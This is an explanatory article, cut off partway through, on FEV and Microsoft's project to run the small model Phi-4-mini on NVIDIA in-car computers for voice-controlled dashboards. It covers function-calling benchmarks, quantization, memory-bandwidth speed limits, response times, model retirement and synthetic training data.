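# FEV and Microsoft's collaboration on efficient AI models for cars

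## What FEV and Microsoft announced

On 9 July 2026 FEV, an engineering company from Aachen in Germany, announced that it was working with Microsoft to run generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, inside cars. Such software usually runs in a data centre, and a car needs a mobile connection to reach it. FEV and Microsoft want to run a much smaller model on an in-car computer from the chip company NVIDIA, so that people on board can control vehicle functions by voice, text or gesture even without a signal. So far FEV has reported one finished piece of work, a demonstration in which a driver changes the dashboard by speaking.

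Most of the public information about the project comes from FEV. Its press contact, Strasdat (2026), gives the full account in *FEV collaborates with Microsoft on efficient AI model approach for in-car applications*, which covers the aim, technology, demonstration and plans. A shorter German version, which FEV (2026) released through the press service APA-OTS, gives the exact date but leaves out the demonstration and the stage of testing. Trade sites mostly repeated the news. AutoTechInsight's *FEV partners with Microsoft on in-car AI using small language models*, for example, restates FEV's points and adds no reporting of its own. The claims are therefore best read as a supplier's description of its own work.

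### The companies and their roles

FEV develops technology for other companies, mainly carmakers. In its company profile, FEV (2026) dates this work to 1978, credits the engineer Franz Pischinger with laying its foundations, and reports 5,600 staff at more than 45 locations. It does not sell cars to the public, so a carmaker has to adopt the system for it to reach ordinary drivers. Much of the announcement therefore makes most sense as an offer to carmakers, or "OEMs" (original equipment manufacturers).

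Microsoft provides the model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, through Microsoft Foundry, its service for building and managing AI applications. Bosch, the German car parts maker, also uses Foundry to design and manage its own cockpit assistant, according to Just Auto's *Bosch to present AI in the cockpit at CES 2026*. NVIDIA provides DRIVE AGX, its family of computers for vehicles, and NeMo, a set of tools FEV used to prepare the training data.

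FEV is responsible for the rest of the work, which Auto Innovations' *Embedded Generative AI for Software-Defined Vehicles* lists as system architecture, AI integration, software development, validation and installation in the vehicle. The list is the trade site's wording, but it agrees with Strasdat, who credits FEV with adapting the model. Neither account describes what Microsoft's engineers did beyond supplying the model and the service around it.

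NVIDIA's role is less clear. FEV's headline presents Microsoft as the collaborator and NVIDIA as the maker of the underlying technology. Thomas Hülshorst, who heads intelligent mobility and software at FEV, describes a collaboration with both companies. Boris Scholl, a vice president of engineering at Microsoft and the only other executive FEV quotes, mentions only FEV and Microsoft. NVIDIA may be a formal partner or simply a supplier.

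FEV probably obtained the model through Microsoft Foundry, adapted it, and then installed the adapted copy on DRIVE AGX, the car's computer. That fits the rest of the announcement, but one sentence describes the model as sitting in Foundry, "powered by" DRIVE AGX, which could be misread to mean that Microsoft's service runs on the car's computer.

### How a language model can operate a car

A language model is a program that continues text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses these to calculate a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each new token requires another round of calculation, so short answers finish sooner than long ones.

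The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text, each time shifting the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, while the large models behind well-known chatbots have many times more. It is a small language model, meaning one with up to about ten billion parameters, which can run outside a data centre. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory and less calculation per token, but it has less general knowledge and can handle a narrower range of requests.

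Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, without changing its parameters. FEV's project centres on where inference happens. If it happens in a data centre, the car has to send every command there and wait for the answer, so the function stops working when the connection drops. A function that runs inference in the car keeps working in a tunnel or an underground car park, but it has to share the car's limited computing power.

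Phi-4-mini-instruct could already follow written instructions but had not learned how FEV's dashboard works. FEV taught it this by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training with examples of a particular task. Here the examples were presumably pairs of a driver's request and the correct response. FEV used synthetic data, meaning examples that a model wrote, instead of collecting them all from people.

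A model that only produces text cannot change a dashboard by itself. The usual solution is a function call, which is structured output that names a vehicle function and its settings for other software to carry out. For example, if a driver says "make the speed bigger and get rid of the music", speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the model turns that text into something like `resize(item="speed", size="large")` and `hide(item="music")`. The dashboard software receives these two lines and redraws the screen. These names are illustrative, since FEV has not published the format its system uses or confirmed that it uses function calls.

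Other researchers have taken this approach with a closely related model. *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling* describes how they compressed Phi-3 mini, an earlier Microsoft model, and adapted it to issue function calls in vehicles. The paper presents this as a more flexible alternative to rule-based systems, in which an engineer has to foresee the phrases drivers will use and link each to an action. Such a system may recognize "hide the media panel" but not "get rid of the music". A language model can map both to the same function because it was trained on many ways of saying the same thing. However, it may also make a new kind of error by producing a well-formed call for the wrong function.

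All this depends on a car whose functions can be changed through software, which the industry calls a software-defined vehicle. The term has no single agreed meaning, but it generally refers to a car in which software determines most functions and the maker can alter that software after the sale. Bosch's *IAA Mobility 2025* connects the idea with over-the-air updates throughout a vehicle's life. A voice command can rearrange a dashboard only if the dashboard is a screen that other programs can control. Cars already on the road must also accept updates if a carmaker is to correct a faulty model in them. The carmakers and suppliers in FEV's market are working on these same questions. Kellerhoff (2026), in *Eliv 2026*, lists shared software, vehicle computers and AI among the main subjects of that year's congress of automotive engineers in Baden-Baden.

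### The dashboard configurator

In the finished demonstration, which FEV calls a dashboard configurator, a person speaks a command in ordinary language, a small language model in the vehicle interprets it, and the dashboard changes. FEV built the configurator in "a few weeks" and credits it with "strong real-time performance".

The short development time is believable, because FEV started from a finished model and existing tools, and generating examples with a model is much quicker than recording hundreds of drivers. It is also an advantage of the approach, since a carmaker with its own screens and functions would have to repeat at least part of the work. But a few weeks was the time needed for a demonstration, in which the developers choose the functions and probably know which commands work. That doesn't show how long the same firm would need to make the system dependable in a noisy cabin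 for drivers with different accents and habits.

FEV describes the wider architecture as multimodal, meaning it can process speech, text and visual information together. Phi-4-mini-instruct handles only text, so other components must convert the driver's speech to text and interpret gestures. FEV does not identify these components or say whether speech recognition also runs in the car. If it runs in the cloud, the configurator needs an internet connection to handle spoken requests. FEV describes the demonstration as "reducing reliance" on a continuous cloud connection, which does not mean that it works without one.

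FEV says the AI functions run inside the vehicle as "modular software services". This means that each function is a separate program with a defined way of exchanging data with the rest. A carmaker could then replace the language model and keep the speech recognition, for example, or add a function later. That would be useful because new models appear every few months, but FEV has not described an example of such a replacement.

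### Three fields under investigation

FEV also names three fields that it is investigating and believes could reach series production (regular manufacture). Some are much more closely related to the demonstration than others.

Voice configuration of the vehicle is the closest. FEV has in mind functions and screens that adapt to different driver profiles or situations, and the dashboard configurator is an early example. A mistake here is usually harmless because the driver can see that the wrong panel has appeared and try again, although even a small correction takes attention away from the road.

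Driver and passenger monitoring means detecting fatigue, distraction or unusual behaviour. FEV expects generative AI to detect these better and to keep working as a backup when a cloud-based system can't be reached. The English text refers to "security-relevant functions", but the German word *sicherheitsrelevant* covers both security and safety. Safety is the natural reading for a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep.

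The most ambitious field is automated driving at SAE Levels 3 to 5. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or constantly supervises while the car steers and brakes. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over within the area or conditions the car is designed for, and the car brings itself to a safe stop if something fails. A Level 5 car would do this anywhere a human could drive. FEV claims that multimodal models improve the recognition of objects, traffic situations and driving paths, especially on complicated city streets and in rare cases.

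FEV gives no results for automated driving or monitoring, and the dashboard demonstration does not show how well either would work. Both require a model to interpret images, such as those of a pedestrian or a drowsy face, which a text-only model like the configurator's cannot do. They need something like a vision language model, which NVIDIA says can analyse images or video and produce text about them. Errors also have different consequences, since a driver can repeat a misunderstood dashboard command but cannot undo a car's failure to notice a cyclist. FEV says such models "improve" recognition, but that has yet to be shown for this project.

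### Progress since July

At the time of the announcement, FEV was testing the results in demonstration vehicles. It planned to build on these results in customer projects and in "near-series applications later this year" (2026). A near-series application is close to what a factory could produce but is not yet in a car on sale. FEV also intends to gradually supplement or replace cloud-based AI functions with models in the vehicle, but gives no dates for this.

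By early December 2026, FEV had added several items to its news page, but nothing further about its work with Microsoft. The most obvious occasion for showing that work was the Aachen Automotive Colloquium, an industry congress held in FEV's home city from 5 to 7 October. EARPA's *Aachen Automotive Colloquim 2026* lists "Mobility Meets AI" among the themes. FEV announced beforehand that it would present work there on software and AI, electrification and humanoid robots. Its summary of the plans does not mention the dashboard configurator, though this would have fitted under software and AI, and FEV may well have shown it.

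With the year nearly over, FEV had not publicly named a near-series application from the collaboration. This is only weak evidence that no customer project was under way, because engineering firms often cannot discuss work for a carmaker until the carmaker does.

### What FEV has not disclosed

The largest omission from the announcement is accuracy. FEV does not say what share of commands the system carries out correctly, how many commands its tests included, or what range of functions the model can operate. A driver who gives ten commands a day would, on average, meet an error every second day at 95 per cent accuracy and every tenth day at 99 per cent.

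The announcement also gives no response time. "Real-time" has no fixed meaning for a voice assistant. A useful figure would cover the time from the end of the spoken command to the change on the screen, including speech recognition, and would specify the computer used. DRIVE AGX has an older generation, Orin, and a newer one, Thor, and FEV does not state which it used or whether the model had the computer to itself. In a production car, the model might have to share it with other functions. FEV adds that running on DRIVE AGX allows a further improvement in "model performance", which probably means speed, since a faster computer does not by itself make the same model's answers more accurate.

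FEV also names no carmaker as a customer and gives no price for its own work or for the hardware in each car, so no one can yet check its claim that local models lower cloud costs. It has not published the terms of its agreement with Microsoft. Carmakers would want to know whether the agreement is exclusive, who owns the fine-tuned model, and who has to maintain it for the ten or fifteen years a car may stay on the road.

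## Choosing a model that fits the car's computer

FEV has not explained why it chose Phi-4-mini-instruct, though an obvious reason is that its partner, Microsoft, makes the model. Judging by figures Microsoft and NVIDIA have published, Phi-4-mini fits easily and should run fast enough on Thor, the newer generation of DRIVE AGX. Researchers' later comparisons suggest that it was probably not the best model of its size for turning requests into function calls.

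### The design of Phi-4-mini

According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Phi-4-Mini represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers (the hidden size) and passes the list through 32 layers, which adjust the numbers to reflect the token's meaning in context. The model then uses the final list to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Phi-4-mini's vocabulary has 200,064 tokens. Microsoft enlarged it to handle more languages. A larger vocabulary usually splits a long German word into fewer pieces, so the model can read and write it faster, but it also needs a larger table. With 3,072 numbers for each token, Phi-4-mini's table holds about 615 million parameters, or 16 per cent of the model. The model uses the same table to turn tokens into numbers and to choose the next token, so it doesn't have to store a second one.

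Within each layer, a mechanism called attention connects a token to earlier ones. In "make the speed bigger and the music smaller", the model has to link "smaller" with "music". For every token, the layer calculates a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. A later token produces a query, which the layer compares with the stored keys. The layer then draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Each layer of Phi-4-mini has 24 query heads that make these comparisons in parallel, and each head works with 128 numbers (3,072 divided by 24). Three query heads share each key/value head, so each layer stores 8 sets of keys and values instead of 24.

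### How well it makes function calls

The usual test is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It gives a model a request and descriptions of the available functions, then compares the model's calls with the correct ones. The simplest prompts offer one function. Others require a choice among several functions, or several calls at once. Some offer no suitable function, so the correct response is to make no call. Another set of "live" prompts comes from real users, and multi-turn tasks involve a longer exchange.

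Phi-4-mini scored 70.3 points in Microsoft's own test, better than its predecessor, Phi-3.5-mini (66.1), but worse than two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B (74.2) and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (78.6). It had a higher average than those two smaller models across all 22 tests in the comparison, with clear leads in reasoning and school mathematics, but those skills are of little use for rearranging a dashboard. It did much better than Phi-3.5-mini on multilingual mathematics but worse on multilingual general knowledge (49.3 against 55.4).

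Later tests of the model without further training produced much lower scores. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report that it scored zero in every category that requires a call. The model often at least partly identified the right call, but 86 per cent of its answers were prose, typically an explanation with the call written as Python code, which the benchmark's software does not recognize. When the researchers also accepted calls in such formats, the model scored 24.7 per cent on the ordinary prompts and 39.2 per cent on the live ones.

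Changing the instructions can make almost as much difference as changing the model. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) found that Phi-4-mini averaged 9.5 per cent on the ordinary prompts when it used its built-in format for function calls. The average rose to 74.9 per cent when they told it to answer only with a list of function names and settings. This probably explains much of the gap between Microsoft's score and the zero. It also makes the model's score before fine-tuning a poor guide to a product like FEV's, because fine-tuning can teach a model to use one fixed format every time.

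It is fairer to compare the candidates after training them on the same examples, as Kovalenko and Redchych did. Phi-4-mini improved to 74.5 per cent on ordinary prompts and 63.8 per cent on live ones, while Qwen3-4B, a model of nearly the same size, reached 84.8 and 76.5. The gap was wider on the tasks the training covered, which involved calendars, contacts and email. Phi-4-mini completed 69 per cent of these, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B each completed 99 per cent, although Qwen3-1.7B has less than half as many parameters as Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's remaining failures were mostly wrong plans, such as sending an email without a recipient.

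Office work needs longer chains of actions than "hide the music", so Phi-4-mini's disadvantage may be smaller on a dashboard. But when no available function suited the request, the trained Phi-4-mini still called one about a quarter of the time. In a car, a driver who asks for something the system doesn't offer could see a different panel change instead.

Another candidate is Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which NVIDIA released in March 2026 for small computers, naming local voice assistants as one of its uses. It scored 61.1 on BFCL's third version, whose overall score includes the difficult multi-turn tasks, so this figure is not comparable with Microsoft's 70.3 for Phi-4-mini. *TinyLLM* (2025) provides a better comparison. It gives Qwen3-4B a score of 62.0 overall but only 35.3 on multi-turn tasks, and gives xLAM-2-3b, a model specialized in function calling, 65.7 overall. NVIDIA intends Nemotron-3-Nano-4B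 for English and programming languages, which makes it an awkward choice for a European carmaker.

*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) starts from a much smaller Google model, with 270 million parameters, and tries to widen its abilities through training data alone. Google released a version of that model trained for seven kinds of phone task. A dashboard with few functions might not need a much larger model, but FEV has not said whether it tried one this small.

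### How much memory it needs

Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, also called weights. Stored with 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take about 7.6 GB. Quantization reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.42 and the software stores it as 7, the highest whole number available, each step is worth 0.06. A weight of 0.20 is closest to step 3, so the software stores 3 and the model later calculates with 0.18. Rounding introduces billions of small errors like this one across the model.

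At 4 bits, the weights would take 1.9 GB. Developers often leave the vocabulary table at 16 bits to protect accuracy, which brings the total to 2.8 GB, with 1.2 GB for the table and 1.6 GB for everything else. The scales take a little more space. These estimates agree well with the sizes Taheri and colleagues list for Phi-4-mini, which are 7.7 GB at 16 bits and 2.5 GB in one common 4-bit format.

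The model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working with. It keeps the keys and values of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For one token at 16 bits, this takes:

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

A context of 4,096 tokens therefore needs 512 MiB of memory. Without the shared heads, it would need three times as much. Phi-4-mini accepts up to 128K tokens, which would take 16 GiB, more than twice as much as its 16-bit weights. A dashboard command needs far less context, but an assistant that has to keep track of a long conversation or search the owner's manual might approach that limit.

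The developer version of DRIVE AGX Thor has 64 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA, so Phi-4-mini would fit easily without quantization. At 16 bits with 4,096 tokens of context, the model would occupy about an eighth of that memory. A production car may have less to spare, since other software needs memory too. The smallest computers need quantization. For example, Jetson AI Lab's tutorial *TensorRT Edge-LLM on Jetson* uses it to run Qwen3-4B on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices.

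Quantization can reduce accuracy, and Phi-4-mini seems more sensitive to it than its closest competitor. In Taheri and colleagues' tests on ordinary BFCL prompts, going from 16 to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any category. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 76.5 to 63.5 per cent when it had to choose among several functions, and from 82.0 to 56.5 per cent when it also had to make several calls. On the simplest prompts, its accuracy rose from 62.7 to 72.7 per cent, which is strange because rounding the weights should not make a model more capable. Some of these changes may therefore reflect how it formats its answers, an effect that fine-tuning could reduce. FEV would still need to test the exact compressed version that runs in the car, because its accuracy may be quite different from the original's.

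### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

On a computer like Thor, which has plenty of memory, the main reason to quantize is speed. For each new token, the processor needs all the model's weights. Its own fast memory is far too small to hold them, so it fetches them from the main memory again and again. The rate at which memory can deliver data is its bandwidth, and this sets an upper limit:

generation speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

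Calculating with a model's weights takes much less time than reading them from memory. At 8 bits, Phi-4-mini's weights take up 3.8 GB, and Thor needs about 14 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for one token, roughly two operations per parameter, would take less than a hundredth of a millisecond at the chip's highest rated speed.

NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 273 GB per second for Thor and 205 GB per second for the older Orin. The rule then gives these limits for Phi-4-mini:

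| How the weights are stored | Size | Limit on Orin (tokens per second) | Limit on Thor (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 7.6 GB | 27 | 36 |
| 8 bits | 3.8 GB | 54 | 72 |
| 4 bits, vocabulary table at 16 bits | 2.8 GB | 73 | 97 |
| 4 bits throughout | 1.9 GB | 108 | 144 |

The choice of format therefore matters more than the choice of computer. Thor has about four times Orin's rated computing power for 8-bit numbers, but its memory is only a third faster, so it can generate tokens about a third faster. The limits don't include the stored context, which the processor also has to read for each token. A few hundred tokens of context add very little, but 4,096 would add about a fifth to the 2.8 GB.

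The rule assumes that only the model is using the memory. If maps, cameras or driving software use it at the same time, the model has less bandwidth. In its guide to building in-car assistants, NVIDIA recommends the AI Box, a separate computer based on DRIVE AGX, partly because it reserves bandwidth for the language model. Thor can also run driving and cabin functions at the same time, and NVIDIA says it keeps them from interfering with each other.

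### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* can be used to check the rule. They come from Jetson AGX Thor, the robotics counterpart of DRIVE AGX Thor, and do not include Phi-4-mini. Qwen3-4B is the closest in size among the models with a similar design. It generated 90.2 tokens per second in NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, and 76.4 in INT4, which stores weights as 4-bit whole numbers.

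Taheri and colleagues list a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B at 2.5 GB. If Jetson's memory is as fast as DRIVE's, the limit for this model is about 109 tokens per second, and the measured speeds are 83 and 70 per cent of that. For Qwen3-8B, at 5.2 GB, the rule gives a limit of 52.5 tokens per second, and NVIDIA measured 53.7 in NVFP4. The measured speed is above the calculated limit because Taheri and colleagues used a different 4-bit format, and NVIDIA's copy evidently had slightly less data to read for each token. The rule works well for estimating speed before buying any hardware.

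Another NVIDIA measurement confirms that fetching the weights is the bottleneck. When Qwen3-4B answered eight requests at once in NVFP4, its total output rose from 90 to 507 tokens per second, because each read of the weights served all eight requests. That helps a data centre with many users, but usually only one person speaks to a car at a time.

Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. In INT4, it generated 81.3 tokens per second, faster than Qwen3-4B in the same format, and occupied about 16 GB. Qwen3.5-27B, which is nearly as large but uses all its parameters for each token, generated 10.5 tokens per second in NVFP4. A car with enough memory could therefore run a model with much broader knowledge than Qwen3-4B at about the same speed.

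### From tokens to a response time

A model has to read the whole prompt before it writes anything. The prompt contains the driver's words and usually a description of the available functions. The model can process these tokens together, so it loads its weights only once for the whole prompt, and computing power matters more than bandwidth. The two 4-bit formats differ greatly in speed at this stage. Qwen3-4B read 364 tokens in 23 milliseconds with NVFP4 but took 116 milliseconds with INT4. Thor's graphics processor can calculate directly with NVFP4 numbers but has to convert INT4 weights into a longer format first.

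A command with two short function calls might take about 30 tokens. In NVFP4, the response time for such a command would be:

0.023 s + 30 ÷ 90.2 s ≈ 0.36 s

The same calculation for other models in NVIDIA's table, with prompts of 364 to 383 tokens, gives:

| Model and format | Reading the prompt | Tokens per second | Time for a 30-token command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, NVFP4 | 14 ms | 170.4 | 0.19 s |
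| Qwen3-4B, NVFP4 | 23 ms | 90.2 | 0.36 s |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4 | 116 ms | 76.4 | 0.51 s |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, NVFP4 | 127 ms | 65.4 | 0.59 s |
| Qwen3-8B, NVFP4 | 33 ms | 53.7 | 0.59 s |
| Qwen3-8B, INT4 | 212 ms | 47.7 | 0.84 s |

Phi-4-mini should run at close to the speed of Qwen3-4B, since their 4-bit versions are about the same size. FEV's claim of "strong real-time performance" is therefore plausible for the language model if the demonstration ran on Thor. The driver would wait longer than the language model takes to respond, because speech recognition also takes time.

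On Orin the wait would be noticeably longer. NVFP4 requires the newer Blackwell design, so Orin must use INT4 or another format. If Qwen3-4B slows in proportion to Orin's lower bandwidth, it would write about 57 tokens per second, or 30 tokens in 0.52 seconds. Reading the prompt would take at least as long as on Thor, and perhaps four times as long if it depends entirely on computing power. The total would be between 0.6 and 1 second. These figures are estimates, but they show why it matters that FEV has not named the computer.

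A longer prompt also delays the response. Describing a hundred car functions might take several thousand tokens. At the speeds NVIDIA measured, Qwen3-4B would need about 0.25 seconds to read 4,000 tokens in NVFP4 and almost 1.3 seconds in INT4. Developers can avoid most of this delay by storing the keys and values for the part of the prompt that never changes, or by training the model to work without the descriptions.

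The software that runs the model also affects its speed. NVIDIA's measurements used TensorRT Edge-LLM, its program for language models on small computers. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, it converts a trained model into a standard file format, compiles that file for a particular chip, and runs the result with a compact C++ program. Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron3 Nano 4B* reports 43.2 tokens per second for that model on the same Jetson computer with vLLM, a different program, compared with 65.4 in NVIDIA's table. Much of this gap probably comes from the number format, since the vLLM version used 8 bits.

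FEV has not named the software it used, and Phi-4-mini may have needed extra work. The *Overview* lists Phi-4-multimodal, a larger relative that also accepts images and speech, but not the text-only Phi-4-mini. NVIDIA's earlier software for DRIVE computers initially supported several Llama and Qwen models but no Phi models. Adding support for Phi-4-mini should be manageable, because Phi-4-multimodal contains the same language model and NVIDIA provides the source code. The *Overview* also lists only Thor computers as officially supported, but Seeed Studio, an electronics company, gives instructions for installing a later release on Jetson Orin.

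### Speculative decoding

The processor spends most of its time fetching weights, so a model can generate text faster if it produces more than one token each time the weights are read. Speculative decoding does this with a second, much smaller model, which quickly drafts the next few tokens one by one. The main model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, just as it reads a prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token, and drafting resumes from there. The answer is the same as if the main model had generated it alone.

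In NVIDIA's tests, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.3 tokens per check, and its speed in NVFP4 rose from 53.7 to 151.7 tokens per second. The speedup was less than 4.3-fold because drafting and checking also take time. In INT4, each check yielded just as many tokens, but the speed rose only from 47.7 to 66.1 tokens per second, because checking several tokens at once requires more calculation, and INT4 is weak at that. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 170.4 to 312.4 tokens per second in NVFP4.

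With this method, Qwen3-8B would complete the 30-token command in 0.23 seconds, less than Qwen3-4B needs without it. The method may suit function calls particularly well, since brackets and the names of settings are easy to predict. However, the small model has to make the same choices as the main one, so if FEV fine-tuned the main model, it would probably have to retrain the small one too. NVIDIA's table also lists no such pair for Phi-4-mini.

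### NVIDIA's minimum requirements

FEV chose Phi-4-mini, a smaller model than NVIDIA recommends for in-car assistants. NVIDIA's guide recommends a model with at least 7 billion parameters that responds in under 500 milliseconds and generates more than 30 tokens per second. Phi-4-mini has just over half that many parameters.

NVIDIA describes a much more ambitious assistant. In one of its examples, a passenger asks when a restaurant outside the window is open, and the assistant has to find the restaurant in the camera image, read its sign and answer aloud. It may also have to plan several steps, use different services and remember what the passenger said earlier. A larger model that can interpret images makes sense for this. FEV's configurator has to select from a limited set of dashboard functions, so a small text model with the right training can be enough. NVIDIA also sells the computers,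 so it has a commercial interest in recommending models that need powerful hardware.

The two speed requirements make sense together for conversation but not for function calls. A spoken answer can begin once the first few words are ready, and 30 tokens per second is much faster than normal speech. A function call can't be used until it is complete, and at 30 tokens per second a model generates only 15 tokens in half a second. To finish a 30-token command within 500 milliseconds, including 23 milliseconds to process the prompt, it would have to generate about 63 tokens per second. Qwen3-4B does this on Thor in NVFP4 and narrowly misses the target in INT4. Phi-4-mini at 16 bits could not reach it on either computer.

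On Thor, speed alone is therefore a weak argument for a model as small as Phi-4-mini, because a model twice the size is fast enough with speculative decoding. The argument is much stronger on Orin, where Qwen3-8B would generate only about 36 tokens per second without speculative decoding, and a 30-token command would take more than a second. NVIDIA offers an Orin version of the AI Box for mainstream cars and a Thor version for expensive ones. A small model is most useful in the cheaper cars, or where the assistant has to share a computer with more important functions.

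FEV's wider plans could still require a larger model. Strasdat presents the system as a local backup for large models in the cloud. If the backup only has to let the driver change the dashboard when the car loses its connection in a tunnel, Phi-4-mini should be sufficient. If it has to answer the same open questions as the cloud model, Phi-4-mini's 3.8 billion parameters will not hold enough general knowledge. For passenger monitoring and automated driving, FEV would need a model that interprets images, though some of these are now small too. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, accepts images, uses about 1.7 GB of memory and writes 111 tokens per second in NVIDIA's tests.

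### A car outlives its model

Suppliers usually withdraw language models long before cars of the same age leave the road. Microsoft retired Phi-3-mini, a 2024 model, and Phi-3.5-mini from its Foundry service on 30 August 2025. It recommended Phi-4-mini-instruct as the replacement for Phi-3-mini. The researchers who adapted Phi-3-mini for vehicle functions had published their work only that January.

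In mid-2026, Microsoft still listed Phi-4-mini-instruct as generally available, with no retirement date. But models on the same schedule are usually available for only a short time. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, is due to leave the service in February 2027, eighteen months after its release. A carmaker that starts selling a car with Phi-4-mini in 2028 should expect to support the model long after Microsoft stops supporting it.

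A model stored in the car keeps working after its provider retires it, while cars that rely on a cloud model have to switch to a successor, which may respond differently to the same command. Phi-4-mini's weights are openly available, so anyone can download them and run the model without Microsoft's service. Unlike with a retired model that was available only through the cloud, a carmaker can keep the original file, train it again years later for a new function, convert it for another chip, or give the work to a firm other than FEV.

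Open weights do not come with maintenance, however. If someone finds a serious fault in Phi-4-mini in 2035, Microsoft may have no reason to correct it, and the carmaker would have to do so itself or pay someone else. For that, it has to keep the weights, the training examples, the tests, and working versions of the software that compressed and compiled the model. It needs the software because a copy prepared in NVFP4 for Thor will not run on Orin.

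A carmaker that moved to a newer model would get better technology, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing for every computer still in use. Over fifteen years, it could easily end up with several generations of AI models running in its cars at once.

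## Training the model to operate vehicle functions

Phi-4-mini can write function calls, but it has no information about the functions of a particular car. To train it, engineers list the functions and their allowed settings, generate example commands with the correct calls, filter out faulty examples, fine-tune the model, and measure its accuracy on commands they held back from training. FEV has published little about how it did this. The best guide is the Phi-3-mini study mentioned earlier, in which Mercedes-Benz engineers did the same job. Their models produced exactly the right calls for 84 to 88 per cent of test commands. That is better than the figure they report for the carmaker's existing speech system, but a driver would still notice errors every day.

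### Listing the functions

A function definition gives the function's name, its purpose and the settings it accepts. In *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling*, the Mercedes-Benz engineers define a seat heating function that accepts one of four seats and an intensity from 0 to 3. The ambient lighting function accepts one of 14 named colour programs, such as "OceanBlue". The temperature function accepts a zone, a unit and a number, which must be between 16 and 28 if the unit is Celsius.

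These definitions allow only 16 different seat-heating calls, but the task is hard because people can ask for each one in many ways. "My back is freezing" doesn't specify a seat or an intensity, so the model has to supply both. Short lists of allowed values make some errors easy to catch, because ordinary software can reject an intensity of 5. Such lists don't work for song titles or addresses, where almost any text could be correct.

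Some commands also depend on the car's current state. For "Make the speed bigger", the model can't choose the right new speed unless it knows the current one. One solution is a function that needs no settings, like the `increase_brightness` function in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*. Another is to give the model the car's current state. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *VehicleWorld*, using a simulated cockpit with 30 devices and 250 functions. With ordinary function calls, Qwen2.5-7B made 33 per cent of the required changes correctly. That rose to 49 per cent when the model was given the current state and wrote the new one directly.

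In the simulation, the task was also much harder with a full set of functions. Without special training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 29 per cent with function calls, and even GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, reached only 70 per cent. A dashboard configurator probably needs a small fraction of those 250 functions.

### Generating and filtering commands

A larger model, called the teacher, usually writes the training examples. For *Extending FunctionGemma*, the researchers gave a teacher the definitions of 15 phone functions and a worked example. The teacher wrote about 300 commands for each function and about 5,000 that combined several functions, such as checking the battery and taking a screenshot. A program then dropped or repaired examples that named an unknown function, lacked a required setting or contained the wrong type of value. About 9,500 examples remained, and the researchers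 set aside a tenth of them for testing.

A filter like this can't detect when a well-formed call is the wrong response to the command. If the teacher pairs "warm up the back seats" with heating for the front, the example passes, and the model learns the mistake. Yang and colleagues checked their test scenarios more thoroughly by running every call in the simulated cockpit and having experts compare it with the request. For a dashboard, a developer could do a similar check by looking at the screen each call produces.

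It also helps to generate the function call before the request. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) chose a function and its settings, then asked a model to write a matching request, because the request and the call agreed more often that way. Their main concern was the lack of variety in synthetic data, since a teacher tends to repeat the same sentence patterns and the most common values. When asked for questions about share prices, it will mostly choose companies like Apple. A teacher writing car commands might similarly favour the driver's seat and 21 degrees.

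Their method produces several candidate requests at a time and scores each by how much it adds to the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings collected so far. It discards unrealistic or mismatched requests, keeps the best of the others, and prompts the teacher model for something different in the next round. A model trained on the resulting data scored about 7 percentage points higher on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, than models trained on equal amounts of data from two earlier methods. The set had only 1,793 examples, so the variety of examples may matter more than their number.

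FEV's accounts differ on how it used NVIDIA NeMo in this process. Strasdat describes synthetic data "curated with NVIDIA NeMo", which suggests that FEV used it to select and clean the data. In the Chinese version of the announcement, FEV (2026) credits NeMo with generating the data. Both could be true, because NeMo includes Data Designer, which uses a language model to write examples, and Curator, which removes duplicates and poor-quality text. Neither tool has built-in information about a particular dashboard's functions, so FEV's engineers still had to supply the definitions and rules. FEV has not said which model wrote the commands, how many there were, or whether people checked them.

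### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the same way as the original training. The software usually scores only how well the model predicts the function call, since the driver will supply the command.

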